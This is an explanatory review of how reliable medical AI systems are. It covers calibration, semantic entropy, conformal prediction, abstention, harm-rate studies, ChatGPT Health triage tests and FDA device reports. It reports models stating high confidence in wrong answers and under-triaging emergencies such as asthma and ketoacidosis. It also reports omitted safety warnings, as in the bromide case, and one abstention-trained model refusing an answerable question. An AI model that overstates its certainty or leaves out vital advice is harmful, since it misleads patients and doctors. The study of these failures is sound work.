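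Even perfect retrieval passes on any false claims in the documents. A hospital that connects a model to its own records gives it the kind of text in which models most often missed false claims in the 2026 study. If an old discharge note wrongly recommends cold milk for a bleeding gullet, the software may find the right note, and the model may repeat the bad advice with an accurate quotation and a correct citation.

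## Whether a model's confidence shows when it is wrong

A doctor can't tell from an accurate citation that the cited advice is bad. An estimate of how likely the answer is to be right could help, if it is lower when the model is wrong. Doctors could then check the answers with the lowest estimates first.

### Where a confidence figure comes from

When a language model answers B to a multiple-choice question about a rash, software can estimate the model's confidence in several ways. It can read the probability the model assigned to the token "B", much as it reads the output of an image network. It can prompt the model to write a percentage next to its answer. Or it can ask the same question ten times and count how many answers agree.

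The output probability comes directly from the network's computation, but a company may withhold it, as OpenAI does for its reasoning models (Machcha, Yerra and colleagues, *Knowing When to Abstain*, 2026). In a free-text answer, the probability also reflects doubt about phrasing as well as facts, because it is split between wordings such as "it is shingles" and "this looks like shingles". Any model can write a percentage, but it generates that number the same way it generates the rest of its text. According to *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026), tuned models state more confidence in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer from a user. Counting how often repeated answers agree requires no access to the network, but takes ten times as much computation.

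Fluent wording does not show how confident a model is. A model can write "the treatment of choice is" whether the next word has a probability of 99% or 30%. *Risk of Guideline Overselling and Certainty Inflation in GPT-5 Responses* compared GPT-5's responses with four European guidelines on the bowel. The responses followed the guidelines closely whether the evidence for a recommendation was strong or weak. Their wording matched the strength of the evidence better only when the prompt asked for this.

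### Calibration and its error

A model is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches the share of answers that are right. Of all the answers it gives at 80%, 80% should be right. The usual measure, expected calibration error (ECE), sorts $n$ answers into $M$ groups by confidence and averages the gaps:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{n_m}{n}\,\big|\text{acc}_m - \text{conf}_m\big|$$

Here $n_m$ is the number of answers in group $m$, $\text{acc}_m$ is the share that are right, and $\text{conf}_m$ is the model's average confidence in them. Suppose a model answers 100 questions.

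| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Share right | Gap | Contribution to the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 80 | 72 | 90% | 0.05 | 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.04 |
| 70% | 20 | 9 | 45% | 0.25 | 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05 |

The error is 0.09, and more than half of it comes from the smaller group. A doctor who believed the 70% in that group would be relying on answers that are wrong more often than right.

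A model can have a low ECE even if its stated confidence does not distinguish right answers from wrong ones. This model got 81 answers right, so its ECE would be zero if it had stated 81% every time. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) therefore also considers discrimination, which is whether right answers get higher confidence than wrong ones. An AUC can measure this, and it is 0.73 for the model in the table and 0.5 for one that always states 81%. The Brier score reflects both calibration and discrimination. It is the average of $(c - z)^2$, where $c$ is the stated confidence and $z$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better, and the model in the table scores 0.136, compared with 0.154 for the constant 81%.

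### Measurements on medical questions

Boie, Reis and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models*, asked six models 2,000 multiple-choice questions, 100 from each of 20 specialties. After each answer, they asked the model to rate its certainty from 0 to 100.

| Model | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.6% | 0.060 |
| GPT-5 | 91.1% | 0.063 |
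| GPT-5-mini | 88.6% | 0.091 |
| GPT-5-nano | 84.6% | 0.092 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 90.4% | 0.094 |
| GPT-4o | 85.7% | 0.127 |

Gemini 2.5 was almost as accurate as GPT-5, but its confidence was a worse guide to whether its answers were right. The models' average calibration error was 0.041 on questions about skin and 0.141 on social and preventive medicine, where they were consistently overconfident. Chance inflates all of these figures somewhat. A perfectly calibrated model that stated 90% confidence every time would still show an error of about 0.02 on a typical set of 100 questions. Chance could therefore account for much of the error on skin, but not for the error on social and preventive medicine.

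Expected calibration error (ECE) ignores whether a model's confidence is above or below its accuracy. A model that always states 90% confidence and is always right has an ECE of 0.10. An ECE of 0.10 therefore does not support Boie and colleagues' interpretation that at least one recommendation in ten is "confidently wrong".

A model's output probabilities seem to be a slightly better guide to whether its answer is correct than the confidence percentages it writes. *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* tested both on 2,487 US examination questions and found that output probabilities had lower, and therefore better, Brier scores for every model. The difference was tiny for GPT-4o, which scored 0.09 with output probabilities and 0.10 with written percentages. All the models tended to be overconfident, especially the small ones.

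Written confidence was a much worse guide to accuracy when models explained radiology findings to patients, a task closer to practice. *Patient-Facing Radiology Communication with LLMs* found a correlation of at most 0.124 between models' confidence and their accuracy, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect match. The models expressed high confidence in 88.4% of their worst errors. The share was 61.5% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 100% for Grok. Developers have since replaced the models in both studies.

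Senoglu, Toschi and colleagues (2026) report in *Just how sure are you?* that models that answer questions about medical images are also overconfident, whether their answers are right or wrong. *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* (2026) tested several prompts, including one that asked for step-by-step reasoning, and none consistently improved calibration. Confidence estimated from repeated sampling scored better than the confidence models stated in writing.

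### The effect of tuning and reasoning

The first phase of training encourages calibration, because the loss is lowest when a model's probabilities match real frequencies. Later tuning rewards other things, such as answers people prefer. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* reports that models are reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before tuning, but that tuning on instructions and human feedback makes calibration worse even when accuracy improves. Benchmarks that reward guessing also contribute to poor calibration.

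Developers can also train models to be better calibrated. Senoglu and colleagues added a penalty similar to the Brier score when training two small image models. Calibration error fell by at least 60% on three sets of medical questions, with no loss of accuracy. *From Answers to Arguments* (2026) trained a model to label its diagnoses as low, medium or high confidence. On 50 cases, each run five times, wrong diagnoses labelled "high" made up 3.1% of all answers, compared with 17.4% for a simpler training method. Of the model's "high" diagnoses, 82.2% were right, which implies that it used that label for only about one answer in six. Some of the improvement may therefore come from using the label less often.

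Evidence on reasoning models seems contradictory at first. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (2025) found that long reasoning improves calibration, even in ordinary models prompted to imitate it. In *AbstentionBench*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tested models on more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. Two models with extra training in reasoning declined to answer 24% less often on average than the versions without it. Machcha and colleagues found that Qwen models also declined slightly less often with their reasoning mode switched on.

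Both findings can be true because a model can state a lower percentage and still give an answer. Kirichenko and colleagues found reasoning traces that expressed uncertainty but ended in a definite answer. A doctor who sees only the final response would not see that uncertainty.

### Semantic entropy

Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, turned agreement among repeated answers into a measure that ignores wording. The input is one question and a model set to vary its answers. Software collects ten answers and puts two in the same group if each implies the other, which a second language model decides. If $p_c$ is the share of answers in group $c$, a simple version of the measure is

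$$\text{SE} = -\sum_c p_c \ln p_c$$

One of their examples is a question about the target of the cancer drug sotorasib. The right answer is a mutant protein called KRAS G12C, but a model sometimes named G12D instead. If six of ten answers mean G12C and four mean G12D, the semantic entropy is 0.67. If all ten mean the same thing, it is 0. Without grouping answers by meaning, ten differently worded answers would score 2.3 even if they all meant G12C.

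Farquhar and colleagues tested open models from 2023 on five sets of questions, one of them from the life sciences. Semantic entropy separated wrong answers from right ones with an average AUC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for a version that ignored meaning. The software can make mistakes when it groups answers by meaning. When some answers gave the year of an event and others the full date, it counted them as different, so the entropy was high even though every answer was right. The method also takes a lot of computation. *Hallucination filtering in radiology vision-language models using discrete semantic entropy* collected 15 answers for each question about an image, which makes 105 pairs to compare.

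Semantic entropy measures only how much a model's answers vary, so it can't guarantee that an answer is true. Suppose a model learned an outdated dose from many old web pages and gives it a probability of 99%. If the model answers ten times, there is about a 90% chance that all ten answers will repeat that dose. The entropy will then be 0, the same as for a fact the model always gets right. More samples would only confirm that the model usually gives the wrong dose. Farquhar and colleagues say their method does not detect such consistent errors.

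In *Multi-Agent Reasoning with Consistency Verification Improves Uncertainty Calibration in Medical MCQA* (2026), consistency checks cut calibration error by 74%, to 0.091, on 250 hard examination questions, but answers that were consistent and wrong remained a problem here too. Asking a different company's model may not help either. In *Benchmarking five large language models in medical genetics*, different families of models gave identical wrong answers to the hardest questions, possibly because their training data overlapped.

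### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction replaces the single answer with a list, and guarantees how often the list will contain the right one. It needs a trained model, a tolerated error rate $\alpha$, and a calibration set of cases with known diagnoses that the model did not train on. For each of these cases, software computes

$$s = 1 - p(\text{true diagnosis})$$

which is high when the model gave the true diagnosis a low probability. With 99 cases and $\alpha = 10\%$, the 90th smallest score becomes the threshold. For a new patient, the software lists every diagnosis whose score is no higher than that.

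Suppose the threshold is 0.85, so that a diagnosis needs a probability of at least 15% to be listed. If a model gives a patient 60% for pneumonia, 25% for heart failure, 10% for a clot in the lung and 5% for cancer, the list contains pneumonia and heart failure.

If the new patient comes from the same population as the 99 others, the score for the true diagnosis is equally likely to fall in any of 100 positions among theirs. It therefore has a 90% chance of being no higher than the 90th, so

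$$P(\text{the list contains the true diagnosis}) \ge 1 - \alpha$$

This holds even for a poor model, whose lists will simply be longer.

The guarantee holds on average across patients. Mehrtens, Bucher and Brinker (2025), in *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification*, applied a variant of the method to photographs of seven skin conditions. The lists met the overall target, but contained the right answer too rarely for melanoma and more often than necessary for ordinary moles. Lists are also of little use when there are only two possibilities, since "benign or malignant" gives a doctor no information. A system could meet a 90% target by listing both possibilities for 90% of patients and only the wrong one for the rest.

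Distribution shift removes the guarantee, because new patients do not resemble the calibration cases. Mehrtens and colleagues trained networks to find tumours on slides from three hospitals. The lists missed their target on slides from two other hospitals, and also on slides like those used in training when the team changed the proportion with tumours. Recalibrating with 1,000 images from the new hospitals restored the guarantee there, but each new hospital would need its own labelled images.

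*Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (Eniolade, 2026) shows that the method can fail badly. Five models for kidney disease, developed on 400 patients from a hospital in India, produced lists that were meant to contain the right answer for 90% of patients. The lists did so for 80% to 98% of test patients from that hospital, but for only 21% to 25% of 97 patients in Boston. The Boston test was deliberately extreme, because seven of the 24 inputs were missing for every patient and only 24% of the patients had kidney disease, compared with 62.5% in the Indian data.

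The lists gave little indication that the models were wrong. One model listed a single answer for each of the 97 Boston patients, and 23 of those answers were right. Exactly 23 of the patients had kidney disease, so the model had probably diagnosed it in everyone. Another model gave more warning, because it returned an empty list for about half the patients when neither answer passed the threshold.

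### Teaching a model to decline

A clinic could also hide answers below a chosen confidence. In the earlier example of 100 answers, hiding the 20 stated at 70% confidence would remove 11 wrong answers and 9 right ones, but would leave 8 wrong answers stated at 95%.

Developers can train a model to abstain by tuning it on questions with known answers, rewarding a right answer most, "I don't know" less and a wrong answer least. This does not guarantee that the model will abstain on the right questions when given new ones. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) describes a trained model that chose "I Don't Know" for a question about the heat-sensitive label on vaccine vials because the question supposedly lacked context. The paper counts this as a success, although the question has a listed answer.

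Without such training, models often answer when they should not. Machcha and colleagues removed key facts from examination questions and added an option to abstain. Annotators reviewed 49 of these questions and judged that the model should abstain on 38. It abstained on seven, five of them correctly. Across the study, adding the option affected abstention and the size of conformal lists more than removing facts did. The longer lists are weak evidence of greater uncertainty, because the added option is itself one more entry a list can include.

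Giving a model more of a patient's record can make it more likely to answer questions it should decline. *ClinTraceBench* (2026) asked four models 1,500 questions about facts that were missing from patients' records. The models answered between 0.6% and 11.7% of the questions instead of declining when they had only the latest visit, and between 9.3% and 30.2% when they had the full record. This may be because a longer record contains more details that resemble an answer.

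The best models have improved quickly on general tests. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) asked models 6,000 difficult factual questions from six fields, including health, and told them to answer only if confident. GPT-5 got 39% right and about half wrong, which means it gave a wrong answer to 81% of the questions it did not get right. On a harder version of the test, *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (Artificial Analysis, 2026), Claude Fable 5.2 got 79% right and about 12% wrong, which is still more than half of the questions it did not get right. Gemini 4 Carbon gave a wrong answer to only 4% of the questions it did not get right.

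A model that declined every question would have a 0% share of wrong answers, so a low share does not by itself show that a model is helpful. *KGHaluBench* (2026) found that GPT-5-Mini and Claude Sonnet 4 declined about half of its general-knowledge questions, which would make them safe but often unhelpful.

### AlphaFold's confidence scores

Confidence scores can work well in protein structure prediction. AlphaFold, a network from Google DeepMind, predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence. It also gives each amino acid, or residue, a score from 0 to 100 called pLDDT. The score estimates how closely the distances between nearby atoms in the prediction would match those in an experimentally measured structure.

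Protein structure prediction suits confidence scores because the right answer is a set of measured positions. *Fold or flop* explains that developers trained a separate part of the network to predict how accurate each residue would be, using experimental structures as the reference. A single protein supplies hundreds of such comparisons, whereas a diagnosis supplies one per patient, and sometimes no test ever confirms it. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction for the human proteome* checked the scores on 10,215 protein chains held back from training, containing about 2.76 million residues, and found them well calibrated.

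Low AlphaFold confidence scores often mark regions that have no fixed shape. *The structural coverage of the human proteome before and after AlphaFold* found that 27% of residues in human proteins score below 50, and AlphaFold's developers advise users to disregard predicted positions with scores that low. Among residues that other software predicts to be disordered, 78% score below 50.

High confidence scores can still mislead because they describe only local accuracy. *AlphaFold Protein Structure Database* warns that two compact parts of a protein can each be right while their relative position is wrong. A newer version, AlphaFold 3, also predicts an ordered structure for some disordered regions, and *The transformative impact of AI-enabled AlphaFold 3* cites a figure of 22% of disordered residues. Tests on the held-out chains could not show how reliable the scores are for proteins whose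 structures nobody can measure.

*AlphaFold predictions are valuable hypotheses* compared very high-confidence predictions with experimental structures. The predictions differed from the experimental structures about twice as much as two experimental structures of the same protein in different crystals differed from each other. AlphaFold's predictions also did not account for ions, chemical modifications or small molecules bound to the protein. A chemist designing a drug to fit a pocket in a protein may therefore need an experiment even if every residue around the pocket has a confidence score above 90.

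## How often wrong advice could harm patients

Relying on a wrong protein structure may waste months of a chemist's laboratory work, while relying on wrong medical advice may physically harm a patient. Error rates are a poor measure of how often such harm occurs, because a wrong answer harms a patient only if someone acts on it, and even then not always.

### From a wrong answer to an injury

Suppose a woman with kidney disease asks a chatbot about her back pain. It writes that ibuprofen is safe for people with weak kidneys, which is an incorrect statement. It then suggests taking the drug three times a day, which is a potentially harmful recommendation. She may take the tablets, ignore the advice or ask a pharmacist first. If she takes them for weeks, they may damage her kidneys, or she may be lucky. The chance of an injury is a product:

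$$\text{injuries per answer} = \text{share with harmful advice} \times \text{share of that advice followed} \times \text{share of those actions that injure}$$

In an invented example where 10% of answers contain harmful advice, patients follow 20% of that advice, and 5% of those who follow it are injured, one answer in 1,000 would lead to an injury. *From model failure to system harm*, a paper from September 2026, gathered evidence on each of these steps but found no estimate of how many injuries occur relative to use.

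An answer can harm a patient even if every statement in it is true. The chatbot could describe sound exercises for back pain but fail to mention that numbness between the legs and loss of bladder control need emergency treatment. This is an error of omission, which means leaving out an appropriate action. Recommending the ibuprofen is an error of commission, which means recommending an inappropriate action. Rates of unsupported statements don't include errors of omission.

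### Rating the advice given in specialist consultations

The most detailed measurement of harmful recommendations is *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025), which the team revised in 2026 to cover newer models. It uses electronic consultations from Stanford Health Care, in which a primary care doctor sends a question to a specialist, who answers from the patient's record. The team chose 100 of 4,356 consultations, ten in each of ten specialties, and changed details such as exact ages to keep the patients anonymous. Specialists then approved ten altered versions of each case, 1,000 in total, with changes that should not affect the advice.

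Eight language models proposed good and bad actions that a doctor might take in each case. Merging duplicates left 4,249 actions, and three doctors rated each one from 1 to 9.

| Rating | Meaning | Error | Potential harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9, 8, 7 | Doctors should do this | Omission, if the answer leaves it out | Severe, moderate, mild |
| 4 to 6 | Uncertain | None | None |
| 3, 2, 1 | Doctors should not do this | Commission, if the answer recommends it | Mild, moderate, severe |

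An error counted as severe only if all three doctors rated it so. Otherwise it dropped to a lower tier.

In one case, an infusion of the cancer drug nivolumab had turned the skin of a 68-year-old woman with advanced melanoma blue and made her blood pressure unstable, but she wanted the next dose in two weeks. GPT-5.5 advised cancelling the dose, contacting her oncologist and referring her urgently to an allergy specialist. Gemini 2.5 Pro, an older model, advised going ahead with a slower infusion and drugs to prevent another reaction.

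Wu and colleagues tested 20 language models and four clinical tools that use retrieval-augmented generation. The advice could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system. Omissions accounted for more than 80% of the severe errors.

The team also scored an imaginary doctor who does nothing in any case. Doing nothing could have caused severe harm in 37% of cases, a higher rate than for any of the systems. Those were the only cases in which all three doctors agreed that an omission could be so serious. If about four-fifths of the worst system's severe cases involved omissions, it missed a vital action in roughly 20 of every 37 cases that had one. Its 24.6% rate of potential severe harm therefore looks better than it is, because most cases had no vital action to miss.

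### Why the clinical tools did better

The four clinical tools, which base their answers on medical articles or guidelines, had the lowest rates of severe error, with no significant differences among them. All systems did worse on the altered cases, but the drop was smaller for the clinical tools than for the general models.

Retrieval may explain this advantage, but so may the instructions that the tools' developers wrote for medical use. When Wu and colleagues added a prompt asking for complete recommendations, the general models improved and the clinical tools got worse, probably because the tools already had suitable instructions. The clinical tools still outperformed the four best general models with every prompt, but the experiment does not separate the effect of the retrieved documents from that of the instructions.

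For these comparisons, the team combined both kinds of error in one score. Precision, $P$, is the share of a system's rated recommendations that were appropriate, and recall, $R$, is the share of the appropriate actions that it recommended. Both give a severe item 24 times the weight of a mild one and a moderate item 8 times. The score is

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Suppose a case has one vital action weighted 24, one moderately important action weighted 8, and two minor actions weighted 1 each, for a total of 34. An answer that recommends the other three actions but not the vital one, and nothing inappropriate, has perfect precision but a recall of only 10/34, or 29%. Its score is 0.45, even though a reader could find no mistakes in what it recommends.

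A second model can catch some of these errors. Wu and colleagues had models review or combine each other's answers, which helped when a strong model did the final review. On average, teams of models from different companies did 2.6 percentage points better than a model that reviewed its own work.

### What the severe-harm rate measures

A language model graded each answer by matching it to the doctors' ratings. It agreed with doctors about as well as they agreed with each other (0.80 against 0.78 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement). But it often counted an action as missing if the answer only implied it. Many of the omissions also concerned counselling and follow-up, which a specialist might expect the other doctor to arrange without being told. The reported share of errors that are omissions may therefore be too high.

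The cases are also not a random sample of medicine. They were puzzling, mostly non-urgent questions from outpatients, and the team selected them partly for their clinical significance. Wu and colleagues warn against treating their figures as rates of real clinical events. The range of 2.9% to 24.6% describes advice that could cause severe harm if a doctor followed it exactly and added nothing.

The systems may also perform worse in ordinary use than in the main test, which used programming interfaces. When testers typed the 100 original cases into clinical products by hand, the products scored lower than the same systems had through the interfaces, although the tests were on different dates.

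Results also depend on who defines harm. In *No-Harm-Jury* (Puertas Gallardo and Ceresa, 2026), five language models rated a small model, Ministral-14B, on its answers to licensing examination questions and flagged 13.4% of them as critical. But they also counted economic, privacy and psychological harm, and Ministral-14B was one of the five raters, so that rate cannot be compared with the doctors' ratings in NOHARM. Puertas Gallardo and Ceresa cite an earlier physician-led study of 222 patient questions, in which models gave unsafe answers 5% to 13% of the time. Developers have since replaced those models.

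### Why readers miss omissions

A doctor who reads "start 500 mg twice daily" can look up the dose, but can notice that an answer leaves out a blood test only by thinking of the test independently. That requires already knowing much of what the answer should contain. Primary care doctors send questions to specialists because they are unsure what to do, so they are badly placed to find what is missing.

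Most automatic checks are poor at detecting omissions. Citations and confidence scores cover only what the model wrote. Repeated sampling could reveal an action that appears in only some answers, but not one that the model always leaves out. Wu and colleagues point out that an incomplete answer from a trusted system looks just like a complete one.

The reviewers who checked consultation notes for Asgari and colleagues could find omissions because they had the full transcripts. A doctor who asks a model for advice has no complete answer to compare it with, so omissions are harder to notice.

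### Doctors with access to a chatbot

Wu and colleagues also ran a randomised study on the 100 original cases. They recruited 101 US doctors in general fields such as family medicine, internal medicine and emergency medicine. Each doctor wrote management plans for six cases: two without AI, two with access to GPT-5.4, and two with any resource they liked. The team varied the order and graded all 606 plans the same way they had graded the models' answers.

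Plans scored higher when doctors had access to GPT-5.4 or to any resource than when they worked without AI. The cases each doctor did with AI were chosen at random, so this is good evidence that access improved the plans. Not all doctors with access to AI used it, and those who did scored even higher. This comparison is weaker evidence because the doctor's skill or the difficulty of the case may have influenced who used it.

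The assisted doctors still scored lower than leading models did alone. They exchanged an average of only 1.8 messages with the AI per case, and those who sent more messages did no better. In the transcripts, GPT-5.4 often suggested appropriate actions that the doctors left out of their plans. If they had added all of its suggestions, their plans would have scored higher than both their actual plans and GPT-5.4's suggestions alone.

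This suggests that doctors and models overlook different things. However, some of the possible gain comes from the scoring, because adding suggestions can never lower recall, and omissions were the main source of severe errors. A real patient might not benefit from a plan that included every test anyone suggested. The study measured written plans, so it cannot show whether patients would have had better outcomes.

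### ChatGPT Health and emergencies

A patient who consults a chatbot at home has no doctor to add what it leaves out, and the most important advice may be how soon to seek care. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a consumer service that gives such advice, on 7 January 2026. Within weeks, the company reported about 40 million daily users seeking health information, according to Mount Sinai.

Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, tested the service within days of its launch. They wrote two versions of each of 30 scenarios, one with only symptoms and history and one with test results and examination findings, which made 60 vignettes. They ran each vignette under 16 conditions, varying the patient's race and sex, whether someone had commented on the symptoms, and whether the patient faced an obstacle such as a lack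 of insurance. This produced 960 answers.

Three doctors used guidelines to decide how urgently each patient needed care. The choices were to monitor the problem at home, see a doctor within weeks, see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, or go to the emergency department. Half of the vignettes had one right answer, and the other half had two acceptable ones.

Among the vignettes with one right answer, ChatGPT Health recommended less urgent care than the patient needed in 33 of its 64 answers to emergencies (52%). In all 33, it advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. It also told 65% of the patients who could have stayed at home to see a doctor, but it sent none of them to an emergency department.

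The 64 emergency answers came from only two scenarios: a worsening asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis, in which a lack of insulin makes the blood dangerously acidic. The asthma scenario accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. The patient had wheezed for 12 hours despite using a rescue inhaler four times, and had slightly raised blood carbon dioxide. ChatGPT Health identified the raised carbon dioxide as an early sign of poor breathing, but treated the patient's ability to speak in full sentences as reassuring.

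The team then tested four textbook emergencies: stroke, meningitis, a severe allergic reaction and a tear in the aorta. ChatGPT Health sent the patient to the emergency department in all 128 answers. Across all six emergencies, it under-triaged 33 of 192 answers, or 17%. This figure is no better as an estimate for real emergencies, because it depends just as much on which emergencies the team chose. A peer reviewer of the paper by Ramaswamy and colleagues also objected that most of the 16 test conditions hardly affected the answers, so the 960 answers were not 960 separate tests.

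### When a friend plays down the symptoms

The exception was a companion's comment, such as "My friend said it's nothing serious". In the vignettes with two acceptable answers, the recommendation shifted in 3.3% of answers when the vignette had no comment and in 13.3% when it had one.

The effect is clear but limited. Some comments exaggerated the danger instead of playing it down, and only 21 of the 40 shifts, with and without comments, were towards less urgent care. Of the 32 shifts with a comment, 30 stayed within the range the doctors accepted. The supplement by Ramaswamy and colleagues shows that, in the urgent and emergency vignettes with one right answer, under-triage was slightly less common with a comment (13.4%) than without one (17.9%), a difference that could be due to chance. The experiment therefore does not show that a reassuring friend makes ChatGPT Health miss clear emergencies.

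The service's suicide safeguard, a banner with a link to a crisis line, was less predictable. For one patient with suicidal thoughts, the banner appeared in all 16 answers when the message contained only symptoms and history, but in none when the message also included normal blood results. The banner never appeared in ten of the 14 vignettes about suicidal thoughts.

### The same vignettes with different answer formats

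The prompt in the triage study required ChatGPT Health to choose one of four letters using only the information in the message, even if it would normally ask a question first. In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) examined how much these constraints mattered.

In the first experiment of a March 2026 study, five models answered 17 scenarios and scored 6.4 percentage points higher when messages were written the way patients write than when they followed a restrictive format. Three models recommended the emergency department when they answered in their own words, but did so at most 24% of the time when they had to choose a letter. The researchers concluded that natural conversation improves triage.

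They withdrew that general claim in October, after running the original 60 vignettes through six leading models. The table shows how often the answers advised the patient to go to the emergency department in the four emergency vignettes. Two language models judged the free-text answers, and the table gives both counts where they disagreed.

| Vignette | ChatGPT Health, original prompt | Six models, original prompt | Six models, patient's wording, free text | Six models, patient's wording, one letter |
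|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ketoacidosis, with test results | 11 of 16 | 12 of 12 | 12 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Ketoacidosis, symptoms only | 16 of 16 | 12 of 12 | 3 or 6 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Asthma, with test results | 3 of 16 | 12 of 12 | 7 or 8 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Asthma, symptoms only | 1 of 16 | 4 of 12 | 0 of 12 | 2 of 12 |
| Under-triage overall | 52% | 17% | 50% | 21% |

With free text, the models under-triaged half of the emergencies by this measure, which overstates how unsafe their advice was. For ketoacidosis without test results, they typically told the patient to check blood sugar and ketones immediately, to see a doctor that day, and to go to the emergency department if the levels were high or the patient could not check them. The judges had to ignore the conditions and score only the main recommendation, so they recorded this advice as care within 24 to 48 hours. Across all the vignettes,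 the decision to seek more urgent care depended, in 60% of free-text answers, on information that the model did not have but that a real patient could have given in a reply.

This is strong evidence that the measured rate depends on the format, but it does not show that the format caused ChatGPT Health's errors, because the six models did much better with the same restrictive prompt. Those models may be more capable than the one behind the service, which appears in the study log as a version of GPT-5-mini.

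Fraile Navarro and colleagues list several limits of their study. They reached the models through programming interfaces and never tested ChatGPT Health. They used only the plain version of each vignette, without comments or obstacles, and by their count ChatGPT Health had under-triaged one of those four emergencies. Their 17% should therefore be compared with one in four, not with 52%. The models also gave a new answer in each format, so the experiment cannot separate a change in the advice from a change in how the judges scored it. The messages still allowed no follow-up.

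The asthma patient with no test results remains a problem in every format. The three doctors in the original study agreed that this patient had to go to the emergency department, but the clinician who audited the replication did not. If the clinician is right, most of the original 52% reflects a disputed standard. But this was one clinician's opinion on a small sample, and a patient whose inhaler has failed four times could be seriously harmed if it is wrong.

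A later study avoids some of these problems. In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, Xiao, Liao and colleagues (2026) asked three newer models 150 questions about breathing and lung problems in July 2026. The models answered in free text, and respiratory physicians graded the answers without knowing which model had written them. Of the 50 questions that called for immediate emergency care, ChatGPT-5.5 advised less urgent care for 8%, Gemini 3.5 Flash for 16% and Grok 4.1 for 22%.

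These are the best available figures for recent consumer chatbots, but they cover only one specialty and 50 emergencies. The models could also still reply only once. When Xiao and colleagues asked all 150 questions again about ten days later, the models gave consistent clinical advice on 94%, 89% and 85% of them, respectively. Some patients would therefore get different advice from the same chatbot if they asked on another day.

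### A man who replaced salt with bromide

Case reports start with an injury. *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a 60-year-old man who came to an emergency department convinced that his neighbour was poisoning him. Within a day he was hallucinating and tried to escape, and doctors held him involuntarily for psychiatric care. His blood contained 1,700 mg of bromide per litre, more than 200 times the upper limit of the normal range. Bromide was once a common ingredient in sedatives, and too much of it causes psychosis, among other symptoms. He recovered over a three-week hospital stay.

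He later explained that he had read about the dangers of table salt (sodium chloride) and decided to remove chloride from his diet. After consulting ChatGPT, he bought sodium bromide online and used it instead of salt for three months.

Nobody knows what ChatGPT told the patient, because his doctors never saw the conversation. They could only infer from the dates that he had used GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. He recalled reading that bromide can replace chloride, which the doctors thought probably referred to other uses, such as cleaning. When they asked GPT-3.5 what could replace chloride, the answer included bromide and a note that context matters, but no specific health warning and no question about why they wanted to know.

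What the man did and the injury he suffered are therefore well documented, but ChatGPT's advice to him is not. It may have told him to eat bromide, or it may have said something correct about cleaning products but left out a warning, which would be an error of omission. When asked about the case, OpenAI referred Live Science to its terms, which exclude use of its services for diagnosis or treatment.

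The cause of a patient's illness can be uncertain even when doctors know that the patient used a chatbot heavily. Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues (2025) describe a patient who had a first episode of psychosis while using a chatbot. They note that it remains unclear to what extent such cases are new illness or a worsening of existing problems.

### Incident reports on medical devices

Manufacturers of medical devices must report certain adverse events to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and doctors and patients may also report them. The February 2026 Reuters investigation *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* examined these reports and related lawsuits. It focused on TruDi, a system that shows surgeons where their instruments are during sinus operations.

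The FDA received seven unconfirmed reports of malfunctions and one of an injury in the about three years TruDi was on sale before its maker added AI in 2021. Reuters found that the agency has since received at least 100 unconfirmed reports of malfunctions and adverse events. Patients have sued, and some allege that the AI contributed to strokes. Reuters could not verify the allegations. Integra LifeSciences, which now owns TruDi, says the reports show only that surgeons were using the system when something went wrong, and that no credible evidence links the AI to any injury.

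The rise from 8 reports to 100 could have several causes. If surgeons used TruDi in 12 times as many operations after 2021, the number of reports per operation would have stayed about the same. Publicity and lawsuits can also encourage people to file reports. Without the number of operations, neither the company nor its critics can show what effect the AI had.

Reuters counted at least 1,401 reports on AI-enabled devices between 2021 and October 2025, according to Modern Diplomacy's *As AI Enters Surgery, Reports Mount of Complications and Mistakes* (2026). At least 115 of these reports mention software or algorithm problems, according to a summary on the news aggregator Ground News. One report from June 2025 alleged that Sonio Detect, prenatal ultrasound software, had mislabelled parts of a fetus, but stated that no patient was harmed.

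Most adverse event reports for AI medical devices describe malfunctions. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* found 489 adverse events for 36 of 691 devices: 458 malfunctions, 30 injuries and one death. *From model failure to system harm* cites another set of 266 reports, of which 16% described actual harm and 4% near misses. The shares differ partly because the researchers searched for different devices, and neither shows what share of patients were harmed.

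The databases make it hard to estimate this more accurately. *Current challenges and the way forwards for regulatory databases* found that device names carry no code for AI, so researchers have to search for products one at a time, and that the detail varies from report to report. The codes for problems are also too broad to help much. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* used a standard category that covers both AI systems and ordinary software, so it could include both a frozen screen and a missed tumour.

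### Why injury reports give no rate

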